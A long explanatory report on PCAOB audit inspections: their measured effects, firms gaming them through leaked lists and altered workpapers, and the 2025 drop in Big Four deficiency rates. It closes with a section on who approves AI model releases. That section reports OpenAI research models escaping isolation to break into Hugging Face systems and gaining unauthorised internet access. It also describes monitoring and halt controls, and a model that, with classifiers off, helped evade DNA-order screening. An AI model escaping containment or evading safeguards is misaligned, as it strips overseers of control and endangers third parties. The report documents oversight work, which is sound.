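Lamoreaux's comparison mainly measures the effect of the threat of inspection, since it depends on whether inspectors could come rather than on what they found. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, looked for an additional effect of the inspection itself. They studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the US but used PCAOB-registered auditors. A first inspection improved these companies' audits by more than the threat alone had.

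This result is difficult to explain as gaming. PCAOB inspectors review audits of companies that report to US investors, so a firm could not have improved its inspection results by working harder for clients listed only outside the US. The firm more likely changed its general methods or training.

### Investors' response to earnings

If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move more when it reports a surprise. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) used this idea to test whether PCAOB inspections made accounts more credible.

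They measured how far each company's share price moved in the three days around its annual earnings announcement, relative to the gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts. The main sample had 4,289 companies whose large US auditors the PCAOB began inspecting in 2003 and 2004. The comparison group was 579 foreign companies that also traded in the US but whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect.

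Before inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price of a company in the first group by 3.7%. The most cautious estimate is that inspections raised this to about 4.4%, an increase of nearly a fifth. That estimate gives more weight to foreign companies similar to the US ones in size and market risk, and subtracts any change in the comparison group. The effect was weak after the limited inspections of 2003 and stronger after the full inspections of 2004.

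The main difficulty is that Congress changed many other rules at the same time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, also introduced audits of internal control, and the Enron scandal may have made companies more careful without any new law. However, the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the control audits, and it was not concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, the companies with the most reason to reassure investors.

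Small auditors provide a cleaner test because the PCAOB phased in their first inspections over three years. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare clients of small auditors it had already inspected with clients of those it had not yet inspected. Investors again responded more strongly to earnings after the first inspection.

The study measures investors' beliefs, which may be wrong. Investors might have trusted audits more because a regulator existed, whether or not auditors had changed how they worked.

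### Audits of internal control

In 2005, 10.0% of the Big Four's opinions on clients' internal controls were adverse, meaning the auditor judged the controls ineffective. By 2010 the share had fallen to 1.9%. Companies may have improved their controls, but the SEC suspected that auditors were missing or failing to report weaknesses. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for these opinions.

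The average share of inspected Big Four audits with a control deficiency rose from about 4% in 2010 to 33% in 2013. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, attribute the rise to closer scrutiny by inspectors, who had changed what they looked for.

The researchers then tested whether firms responded, using 13,933 opinions on internal control for 2010 to 2013 from eight firms inspected every year and 94 inspected every three years. They compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes common to all firms. When a firm's control deficiency rate rose from 2.7% to 38.5%, the predicted chance that it would give a client an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%.

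Findings unrelated to internal control had no such effect, which suggests that firms were responding to the specific criticism. After a critical report, firms were also more likely to issue adverse opinions to companies whose accounts later proved wrong. Those companies almost certainly had weak controls, so the firms had not merely become more pessimistic about every client.

DeFond and Lennox also considered whether firms issued adverse opinions to please the inspectors. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better results in the next inspection. After critical reports, audit fees rose at the firms inspected every year, which is consistent with those firms doing more work. Fees at the smaller firms did not rise significantly.

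The improvement was real but small. Among Big Four clients that later restated their accounts, the share that received an adverse opinion on their internal controls at the time rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 9.0% in 2013. In 2013, auditors still approved the controls at about nine in ten of these companies.

### What firms do after one audit is inspected

The studies above follow whole firms or their clients. Aobdia used the PCAOB's confidential records to follow individual audits inspected from 2003 to 2013. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) summarizes the results.

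After inspectors found an opinion unsupported, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client's next audit, compared with uninspected audits. Partners worked 20% more hours. The client was less likely to restate its accounts two years later. Aobdia argues that firms would not assign so much expensive partner time just to fix paperwork.

Auditors also spent more hours on uninspected audits if the same partner or office had received a finding on another audit. Quality rose most when the PCAOB had also criticized the firm's quality control system, which suggests that correcting a firm-wide problem helps more clients than correcting one audit.

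By contrast, a clean inspection lowered audit quality the next year and audit hours the year after that. The team may have concluded that it was doing more than the standard required, and it knew that inspectors were less likely to return soon. Firms that specialized in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients had hired them for better work.

Part of this pattern could be chance, because a team that gets a finding after an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway, and one that passes after an unusually good year will often do worse. But chance doesn't easily explain extra work on a different audit run by the same partner.

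In Aobdia's data, 72% of inspected audits passed. The PCAOB inspected about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms, so each year about 36 teams per firm would have had reason to relax after passing, and 14 would have had reason to work harder after failing. Aobdia still believes the overall effect of inspection is positive, and suggests that random inspections would give teams less reason to relax after a pass.

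Findings can also change who audits a company. After a finding at one of the larger firms, a client was more likely to leave, and the firm was more likely to drop a difficult client. Aobdia saw neither pattern at smaller firms, where some clients may prefer an auditor who asks few questions.

### Outcomes that inspectors do not decide

A fall in the deficiency rate is weak evidence that inspection works, because inspectors decide what counts as a deficiency. The studies above rely mainly on outcomes that inspectors don't determine, although each of these can also be misleading.

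| Outcome | Who determines it | How it could look better without better audits |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency rate | Inspectors | Inspectors become lenient or pick easier audits, or firms prepare only the audits they expect inspectors to pick |
| Restatements | The company, usually with its auditor | Fewer people look for errors |
| Adverse opinions on controls | The auditor | The auditor becomes more cautious without testing more |
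| Hours worked | The audit firm | Staff spend the extra time on paperwork |
| Share-price response to earnings | Investors | Investors trust the regulator more than its work deserves |

These measures have largely unrelated weaknesses, so they would probably not all have improved if audits had stayed the same. However, several of the researchers, including Aobdia, Gipper and Leuz, held PCAOB posts. The PCAOB checked Aobdia's work for confidential details but could not stop him from publishing unwelcome results.

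A larger limitation is that nearly all the data come from the PCAOB's first decade, when firms were adjusting to outside inspectors for the first time. A regulator's early inspections may achieve more than its later ones. The studies also can't show whether better audits caused the low deficiency rates of 2025.

A newer study, *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, however, found no link between PCAOB inspections of Big Four audits and later restatements. It used public data to infer which audits had been inspected. Inspection could still have helped, because the PCAOB picks companies with warning signs. Those companies would normally restate more often, so improvements in their audits could have offset the higher risk.

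### Effort where someone will look

The same study found that outsiders could predict inspections fairly well. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) describes the method. The SEC logs the internet addresses that open company filings on its website. The researchers identified the PCAOB's addresses and recorded which filings its staff read from 2007 to 2016. For auditors inspected every three years, these searches rose by 61% to 132% in inspection years, which confirmed that the searches were related to inspections.

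The researchers then built a model that used only public facts about each company, such as its size or whether it had changed its auditor or finance chief. For Big Four audits, the model's predictions came close to the PCAOB's actual search activity. According to Min Shen, one of the researchers, inspectors review the audits of companies as large as Apple and JPMorgan Chase almost every year.

An audit firm could make similar predictions, and it knows more about its clients than the researchers did. If it put its best staff on the audits likely to be inspected, its deficiency rate would fall. Those audits would improve, but the others might get worse.

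Audit teams concentrate their effort on the audits they expect their own firm to inspect. Large firms inspect a sample of their own audits, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* shows that teams can often predict which ones. The extra effort makes a good rating more likely, and the companies' accounts show some improvement that year. After a good rating, though, effort returns to its earlier level.

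After an audit gets a bad rating in a firm's internal inspection, the audit team works harder on that client's later audits. The extra work improves the client's accounts only if the PCAOB has not found the firm's internal inspection programme deficient. Internal inspections can therefore help, but their quality matters, especially if the PCAOB starts to rely on them.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

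From 2015 to 2017, David Middendorf, who headed KPMG's Department of Professional Practice, obtained confidential lists of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. According to George Mason University, the lists came from PCAOB staff who had moved to KPMG or were seeking jobs there. Researchers later used the transcripts of Middendorf's 2019 trial to identify 40 KPMG clients on the lists.

KPMG had received many findings in earlier inspections, and its leaders wanted better results. The SEC found that once senior staff had the lists, they ran a programme to review and revise the workpapers of selected audits after KPMG had issued its opinions. In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order and agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. The order also covered a separate scheme in which KPMG auditors shared answers to internal training exams, and it required the firm to hire an independent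 consultant to review its ethics controls.

Federal prosecutors had charged six people in January 2018, and a jury convicted Middendorf of wire fraud in March 2019. The legal basis for that verdict weakened in December 2022, when the federal appeals court in New York ruled in a separate case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a government agency's confidential plans for regulation were not "property" under the fraud laws. The KPMG prosecutions had treated the PCAOB's inspection plans as property.

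An invented example shows how such a scheme distorts the deficiency rate. Suppose a firm has 150 clients and lacks support for 40% of its opinions, and inspectors plan to review 25 of its audits. Ten of the 25 should be deficient. If the firm gets the list of planned inspections and repairs six of those ten files in time, inspectors will find four deficient audits and report a rate of 16%. The firm will still have about 50 unsupported opinions among its other 125 clients.

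Some of the late work might still benefit investors, although they had already relied on the opinion. If the team traced Harrow's sales to delivery notes, it could discover the misdated deliveries. But to correct the error, the team would have to expose its own scheme.

### Altered workpapers and the 14-day deadline

Even without a stolen list of planned inspections, a firm can alter audit files once the PCAOB tells it which audits will be inspected. In December 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, its largest penalty at the time. The PCAOB found that the firm had issued false audit reports and that its staff had altered workpapers to hide the problems from inspectors. Some of the firm's auditors also gave false testimony during the investigation.

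AS 1215, the documentation standard, makes such changes harder once the file has closed. A firm must finish its audit work before it releases its report, and then has a limited time to assemble the final file. During that time, staff may sort papers and discard superseded drafts. Afterwards they may not delete anything, and any addition must show the date, the name of the person who made it and the reason.

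The assembly period is the easiest time to add, unnoticed, work that nobody did before signing, because changes to the file look normal then. Cutting the period from 45 days to 14 leaves less time to do this. The new limit applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 for firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and a year later for smaller firms.

Suppose Harrow's auditor released its opinion on 27 February 2026. The new rule requires the audit file to close by 13 March, instead of 13 April under the old rule. If someone leaked the inspection list to the firm in late March, the team could no longer add a sales test without recording when and why it was added.

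Even with the shorter deadline, a firm that obtained the list before it signed could improve the chosen audits and neglect the others, and every record in the chosen files would be genuine. The deadline also works only if there are reliable records of when staff created or changed each document, since someone willing to invent a test may be willing to backdate it. Inspectors could check the dates against a log that the audit team cannot edit.

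### Whether firms fix their quality control systems

Correcting one audit does little for a firm's other clients, so the PCAOB's criticisms of quality control systems could matter more than its findings on individual audits. Firms have 12 months to fix quality control problems, and during that time they sent PCAOB staff an average of two draft responses and received comments on them.

The PCAOB found at least one problem still unfixed in about 34% of its 2024 decisions. It inspects only 14 firms every year, so most of these cases probably involved smaller firms, and the figure is weak evidence about the Big Four.

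After second reviews of audits, the Board most often rejected firms' efforts to fix problems with auditors' independence, such as failures to disclose their own financial holdings. Problems with testing clients' controls came next, followed by supervising audits and reporting who took part in an audit. Some of these problems are hard to fix because they depend on many people's judgement. Reporting who took part mostly requires filing a correct form on time, so a firm that can't fix that in a year probably hasn't fixed its supervision.

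A successful result is harder to interpret. It means the Board was satisfied with what the firm did within the year, which may include new training, checklists or staff, but later audits may not have improved. The criticism then stays secret, so outsiders cannot compare the firm's audits before and after the fix.

The threat of publication evidently does not persuade every firm to fix its problems. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released criticisms it had withheld from two more old inspection reports. By then, investors had gone at least a year without knowing about them.

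## Why did the Big Four's rate fall to 8% in 2025?

The fall from 20% to 8% was too large to be due to chance. Audits probably improved, since the rate had already dropped under a stricter Board, and the PCAOB's acting chair announced a further drop months before the current chair took office. More lenient inspection may also have contributed, particularly to EY's fall from 28% to 5%, but there is no direct evidence of it.

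### Ruling out chance

Inspectors found 50 of 255 Big Four audits deficient in 2024 and 20 of 256 in 2025. If the auditors' work, the choice of audits and the inspectors' standards had all stayed the same, chance alone would have split the 70 deficient audits between the two years, with about 35 expected in each. A random selection of 256 of the 511 audits would include 20 or fewer deficient ones about once in 13,500 tries.

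George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, gives almost the same odds in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

| Firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 | Odds of so large a fall by chance | Kramer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 50 of 255 | 20 of 256 | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 14,000 |
| EY | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 6,000 |
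| Deloitte, KPMG and PwC together | 32 of 191 | 17 of 192 | 1 in 65 | – |

Kramer's figure for EY is close to what a common approximation gives, but that approximation is less accurate when a count is as low as three. Even 1 in 3,600 makes the drop seem more surprising than it was, because EY drew attention for having the biggest drop. The chance that at least one of four firms would show such a drop is about 1 in 900, which is still very small.

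These odds show only that something changed, not whether it was the audits, the selection or the inspectors' standards.

### The case for better audits

The 2025 inspections mostly covered audits of 2024 accounts, for which firms signed their opinions in early 2025. Erica Williams still chaired the PCAOB then, and firms had reason to fear it. In 2024 the Board imposed $35.5 million in penalties in cases about audit work, more than in the previous four years combined, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. A more lenient Board could later have softened the inspectors' findings, but it could not have changed the quality of those audits.

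Firms had also been changing how they worked since 2023. Besides the extra training and supervision, the larger firms had put more resources into their national offices, the central teams that support audit quality, according to PCAOB staff. Such changes can take several years to reach every audit team. In a PCAOB release, Williams gave her Board some of the credit for the 2024 results, saying it had "challenged the audit profession to do better".

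EY attributes its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. According to Accounting Today, this included wider use of AI and data analytics, continuous training, and a redesign of audit work so that teams focus on the areas that need the most judgement. Deloitte told Ho and Flook that it improves audits through a "human-led, AI-powered approach". Neither statement links these measures to specific deficiencies that the firm no longer has, and both firms benefit if clients believe the explanation.

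Kramer finds a modest improvement plausible but 8% improbable. A straight line through the Big Four's 2022 to 2024 rates gives 17% for 2025, and a line through 2023 and 2024 alone gives 14%. Kramer would also have expected progress to slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up.

However, these forecasts are imprecise because each year's rate comes from only a few hundred audits. If the samples were random, the 14% forecast would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so 8% is within its range. The 17% forecast would have a margin of about 8 points, which puts 8% just outside its range.

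EY accounts for most of the fall beyond what earlier trends would predict. The combined rate at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC fell from 22% in 2023 to 17% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Another five-point fall would have brought it to 12%. EY's rate had been falling by nine points a year since 2022. Another nine-point fall would have left it with about 12 deficient audits in 2025, but the published report lists three.

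### The case for a more lenient regulator

Kramer suspects that the PCAOB came under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. Williams left on 22 July 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) says she was forced out. George Botic, a Board member who had earlier run the inspection programme, became acting chair.

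The SEC then replaced every Board member except Botic. Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, took office as chair on 10 February 2026. New administrations often replace Board members, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* points out, but the SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget and made it reduce its staff. SEC Chair Paul Atkins called on the new Board to provide "sensible, efficient oversight", according to King & Spalding.

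Enforcement weakened too. Cornerstone Research counts 28 cases about audit work in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. Those counts overstate the change, because the PCAOB finished ten such cases in the second half of 2024 and nine in the second half of 2025. The drop in penalties is stronger evidence, because the Board imposed over 98% of the year's $17.6 million while Williams was chair.

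Kramer's most specific evidence is the dates on the inspection reports. In 2025 all four reports were dated 26 February. In 2026 the Deloitte and KPMG reports were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer points out that the new Board members were ready to approve two of the reports in May, which suggests that needing time to learn the job doesn't explain why the other two came later. A firm may have persuaded the Board to remove findings from its draft report, or persuaded the SEC to overturn findings the Board had already approved.

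Intervention by the SEC looks unlikely. Kramer found none of the redacted reports that the PCAOB normally publishes during an SEC review. The timing of EY's report doesn't fit a review either. The PCAOB published it 22 days after its date, before the end of the 30 days a firm has to ask for a review.

If the Board itself removed findings, the public could not tell. Kramer is particularly concerned about EY because Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work there, as did Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant. Kramer wants confirmation that all three stayed out of any dispute over EY's findings. No public evidence shows that there was a dispute or that any of them took part in one.

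Kramer also finds the PCAOB's silence suspicious. When the PCAOB released its inspection reports in March 2025, it also released a staff study explaining the improvement, but it released no such study with the August 2026 reports.

Kramer concedes that the theory involves "piling one speculation on top of another", but considers it even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to massive improvements at four firms at once.

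### Weighing the explanations

On 25 September 2025, Botic told a group of investor advisers that preliminary results showed lower deficiency rates at the six largest firms. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reports that Botic was certain rates would fall but thought it too early to say by how much. Logothetis took office more than four months later, so the new Board can't have caused the whole fall.

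The new Board's members approved the final reports on the 2025 inspections, but Going Concern dismisses suspicion of them because they were not in office when the inspections took place. Inspectors may also have become more cautious on their own in 2025, when Congress was considering whether to abolish the PCAOB.

If the Big Four's audits had not improved at all, inspectors would have had to become 60% less likely to report a deficiency in the same work. Results at other firms make a general change of that size implausible. The PCAOB inspects foreign members of the global networks under the same programme as the Big Four, and the foreign members' deficiency rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. If inspectors had also become 60% less likely to report deficiencies at these firms, their 2025 rate would have been about 65% by 2024 standards, so their audits would have had to get drastically worse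 in a single year.

Inspectors could still have become more lenient only towards US firms, but the rate at mid-sized US firms fell even more steeply than the Big Four's, from 52% to 18%, according to Jha. This doesn't suggest that inspectors favoured the largest and most influential firms. It also makes EY's $1 billion a less convincing explanation, since much smaller firms improved by more percentage points than EY did. The brokerage results are further evidence against broad leniency in the US, since the share with faults fell only from more than 75% to 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax.

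A change in which audits PCAOB staff selected could have lowered the rate, but probably not to 8%. The PCAOB's priorities for 2025 were similar to those for 2024. At the firms inspected every year, the 2024 deficiency rate was 19% for randomly selected audits and 33% for all inspected audits. If the same ratio held for the Big Four, even a complete switch to random selection would have lowered their rate only from 20% to about 11%.

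The Board would also have had to remove many findings to bring the rate down to 8% by itself. If inspectors had originally found deficient audits at the rates Kramer's trend lines predict, the four draft reports would have listed 36 to 44 of them, and the Board would have had to clear 16 to 24. The timing of the reports doesn't fit this explanation either, because Deloitte's was one of the first two finished and its rate was as low as EY's.

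Better audits therefore probably explain most of the fall at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, whose results are close to their earlier trend. EY's result is more doubtful, because nine more deficient audits would put the firm back on its trend and its report was finished last. But a long dispute over one or two findings could have delayed the report without changing the rate much.

The PCAOB has not settled the matter, and in October 2026 it was still looking for the causes.

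### Records that would settle the dispute

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Comment forms from 2024 and 2025 | Did inspectors report fewer possible deficiencies? |
| Draft reports and final reports | Did findings disappear after inspectors had made them? |
| Firms' objections, Board votes and recusals | Who removed a finding, and why? |
| Requests for SEC review and the SEC's replies | Did the SEC intervene? |
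| Lists of selected audits, with the reason for each choice | Did staff pick easier audits? |
| A second inspection of files from both years | Did inspectors become more lenient? |

Comparing draft reports with final ones would test Kramer's theory most directly. If EY's draft listed 12 deficient audits and the final report three, removing findings would explain most of its unusual result. If the draft listed only three or four, the Board did not cause the fall, although inspectors might have been lenient before writing it.

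To check for leniency at that earlier stage, a new team could reinspect a sample of the same files without seeing the original results. If the team also found far fewer deficiencies in the 2025 files, that would mean the audits had improved or staff had picked easier audits to inspect. Similar rates in both years would mean the inspectors had changed their standards. With about 130 randomly chosen files from each year, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 20% to 8%.

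The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps most of these records confidential, but Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditor for its letters to the Board or the SEC and for the comment forms behind any dropped finding. Audit committees of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must already get a yearly report from their auditor on material issues that regulators have raised. Kramer also believes Congress could demand the records for a public hearing, though no court has ruled on whether the confidentiality rule would prevent this.

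### The plan to inspect quality control systems

Going Concern advises sceptics to wait for next year's reports, which will cover the first inspections under the new Board. Those results may be hard to compare with earlier ones because the PCAOB is redesigning its inspections.

PCAOB chairman Logothetis set out his plan on 4 June 2026 (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Inspectors would concentrate on each firm's quality control system and read individual audit files mainly to see whether that system works in practice. He argued that inspectors now draw conclusions about a firm's whole system from a sample of audits that is not statistically representative, and do little to test the system directly.

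Logothetis's main reason is that bad audits usually result from a badly designed or badly run system. At Arthur Andersen, he said, people sometimes knew the right accounting answer, but the firm had no reliable way to make sure it prevailed. In the early 2000s, Adelphia's auditor flagged the company as risky and assigned a special review partner, but the government alleged that the partner's involvement did not give the firm effective control over the outcome. More recently, Marcum allegedly grew faster than its capacity to supervise its audits of SPACs, which are shell companies that raise money to buy a business.

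He also thinks inspectors sometimes look at the wrong part of an audit. In April he gave the example of Coca-Cola, which EY has audited for about a century. He said that reviewing EY's work on Coca-Cola's inventory "would mean nothing" and that inspectors should examine its income taxes instead (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*).

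The plan has some support. The Center for Audit Quality wants inspections to focus more on quality control, and Aobdia found that audits improved most when the PCAOB had also criticized the firm's quality control. But the law keeps these criticisms secret if the firm fixes the problem in time, so investors could learn less even if inspectors learned more. Logothetis says he does not intend to move findings into less visible parts of the reports. He also promises to keep "a baseline of traditional file reviews", although the number of files and how staff choose them will change.

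Those changes could make the deficiency rate rise or fall even if audits stayed the same. Suppose 10% of a firm's audits come from poorly supervised offices, where 40% of opinions lack support, compared with 5% at its other offices. The firm's overall rate is 8.5%, and a random sample would show roughly that. If inspectors used the firm's own monitoring to identify the weak offices and took half their sample from them, they would report about 22.5%. A firm that monitored itself honestly could then have a higher reported rate than one that didn't know which of its offices were weak.

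The reported rate could also fall if inspectors stopped counting some deficiencies. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* reports a call in May for the PCAOB to distinguish genuine errors from "paperwork issues". It is reasonable to treat a late form as a paperwork issue, but a missing record may mean that nobody did the audit test.

The PCAOB could keep its results comparable by choosing a fixed number of audits at random each year, inspecting them the old way and publishing their deficiency rate separately. The baseline reviews could serve this purpose if staff selected them by the same method every year.

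Since June, the Board has mostly been preparing for the redesign. In July it named the 12 members of its Inspections Modernization Council (Bramwell 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*) and asked for public comment on its goals for 2026 to 2030 (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

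The Board has also moved to loosen QC 1000, the new quality control standard on which the redesign depends. In his June speech, Logothetis said some commenters had found certain requirements costlier than expected. That month the Board proposed dropping several requirements, including a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. An outside check would be especially useful if inspectors rely more on firms' assessments of themselves.

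In September the Board adopted amendments that ease its quality control standard, QC 1000 (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved them on 2 November, which allows the standard to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

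## Who approves the release of an AI model, and on what evidence?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company's own people decide whether to release a model, mostly on evidence the company produced. Outsiders test some models before release and occasionally review the company's argument that a model is safe. In 2026 one of these reviewers, the nonprofit METR, found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

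A deployment approval is a company's decision to let its staff or the public use a model. The approval file records the evidence and reasoning behind that decision, much like an auditor's workpapers. Outsiders normally see only what the company publishes from it, usually in a "system card", a report on the model's test results and safeguards.

### Who decides and who can object

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

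This procedure may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Accounts also differ on who now does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

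Anthropic has changed its rules more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision and informed the board before going ahead. A February 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause.

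The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It relies heavily on risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how much risk its models pose, and it sets rules for outside reviews of those reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic. The Trust's members choose part of Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than managers to want a quick release. But the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 risk report, as the commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

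Internal councils at Google DeepMind have approved the company's plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin" and concludes that the company still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

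### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table draws on two news accounts, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese).

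| Stage | What the model can reach | Main checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Does the model behave as intended, and can monitors detect unsafe actions? |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
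| Public release | Whatever outside users connect it to | None, but OpenAI keeps looking for misuse and misbehaviour |

OpenAI had learned in July that a review just before public release comes too late for some risks. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

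Monitoring worked better in September, when another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

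The reviews can delay a release. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But outsiders can't tell how often a review led to a refusal, or what evidence was missing, without the approval files.

OpenAI currently requires reviews, but it eventually wants the evidence to take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

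Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has required safety case reviews before large internal rollouts as well as public releases of models that reach certain capability thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The team has to show that it has identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.

### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, gives the most detailed answer. It covers risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of human control. A model in the middle tier for cyberattacks substantially helps a small group attack at scale, while one in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended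 critical systems without human help.

Before release, OpenAI tests a model against preset scores that indicate it may have reached a new tier. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the scores alone don't determine it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier when it could not rule this out. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

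The company then has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. For example, it might approve a model on the assumption that a classifier, a program that screens requests, blocks nearly all dangerous questions about biology. If users found a reliable way around the classifier, that assumption would no longer hold, even if the model had not changed.

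However, the framework doesn't set an acceptable probability of disaster or a minimum amount of evidence, so two careful reviewers could read the same file and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

### The approval of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may release a model rated High only after sufficiently reducing the risks, and a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. Because OpenAI had rated the model capable of serious harm, the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards.

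The evidence for the release decision included outside tests for biological risks. SecureBio, an independent organization that runs such tests on AI models, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before the release. It tested versions of the model with and without various safeguards and reported its first findings on 30 October (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*).

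With its biology classifiers switched off, the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio then asked an early version without classifiers for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. It refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same set-up.

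After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the weakness mattered mainly for users who got past the classifiers or were allowed to work without them.

SecureBio found a gap in time for OpenAI to close it. An audit inspector cannot do this, because inspections take place after the audit opinion is public. The model's perfect score on the second attempt is limited evidence that the fix was general, because OpenAI knew by then which test the model had failed. Testing the model on new requests that OpenAI had not seen would be better evidence.

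The next table shows who produced some of the evidence. The first two tests are OpenAI's own, and the third came from an outside firm (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The last three rows are checks that OpenAI says it applies to its most capable models generally.

| Evidence | Who produced it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the results of biology experiments | OpenAI, with 21 unpublished results from seven academics | Predictions are compared with the real results |
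| Inventing methods in computational biology | OpenAI | Accuracy is measured on data the model has not seen, and novelty is graded separately |
| Running a simulated laboratory | Sequitur Research, an outside firm | The model modifies the DNA of harmless organisms in simulation |
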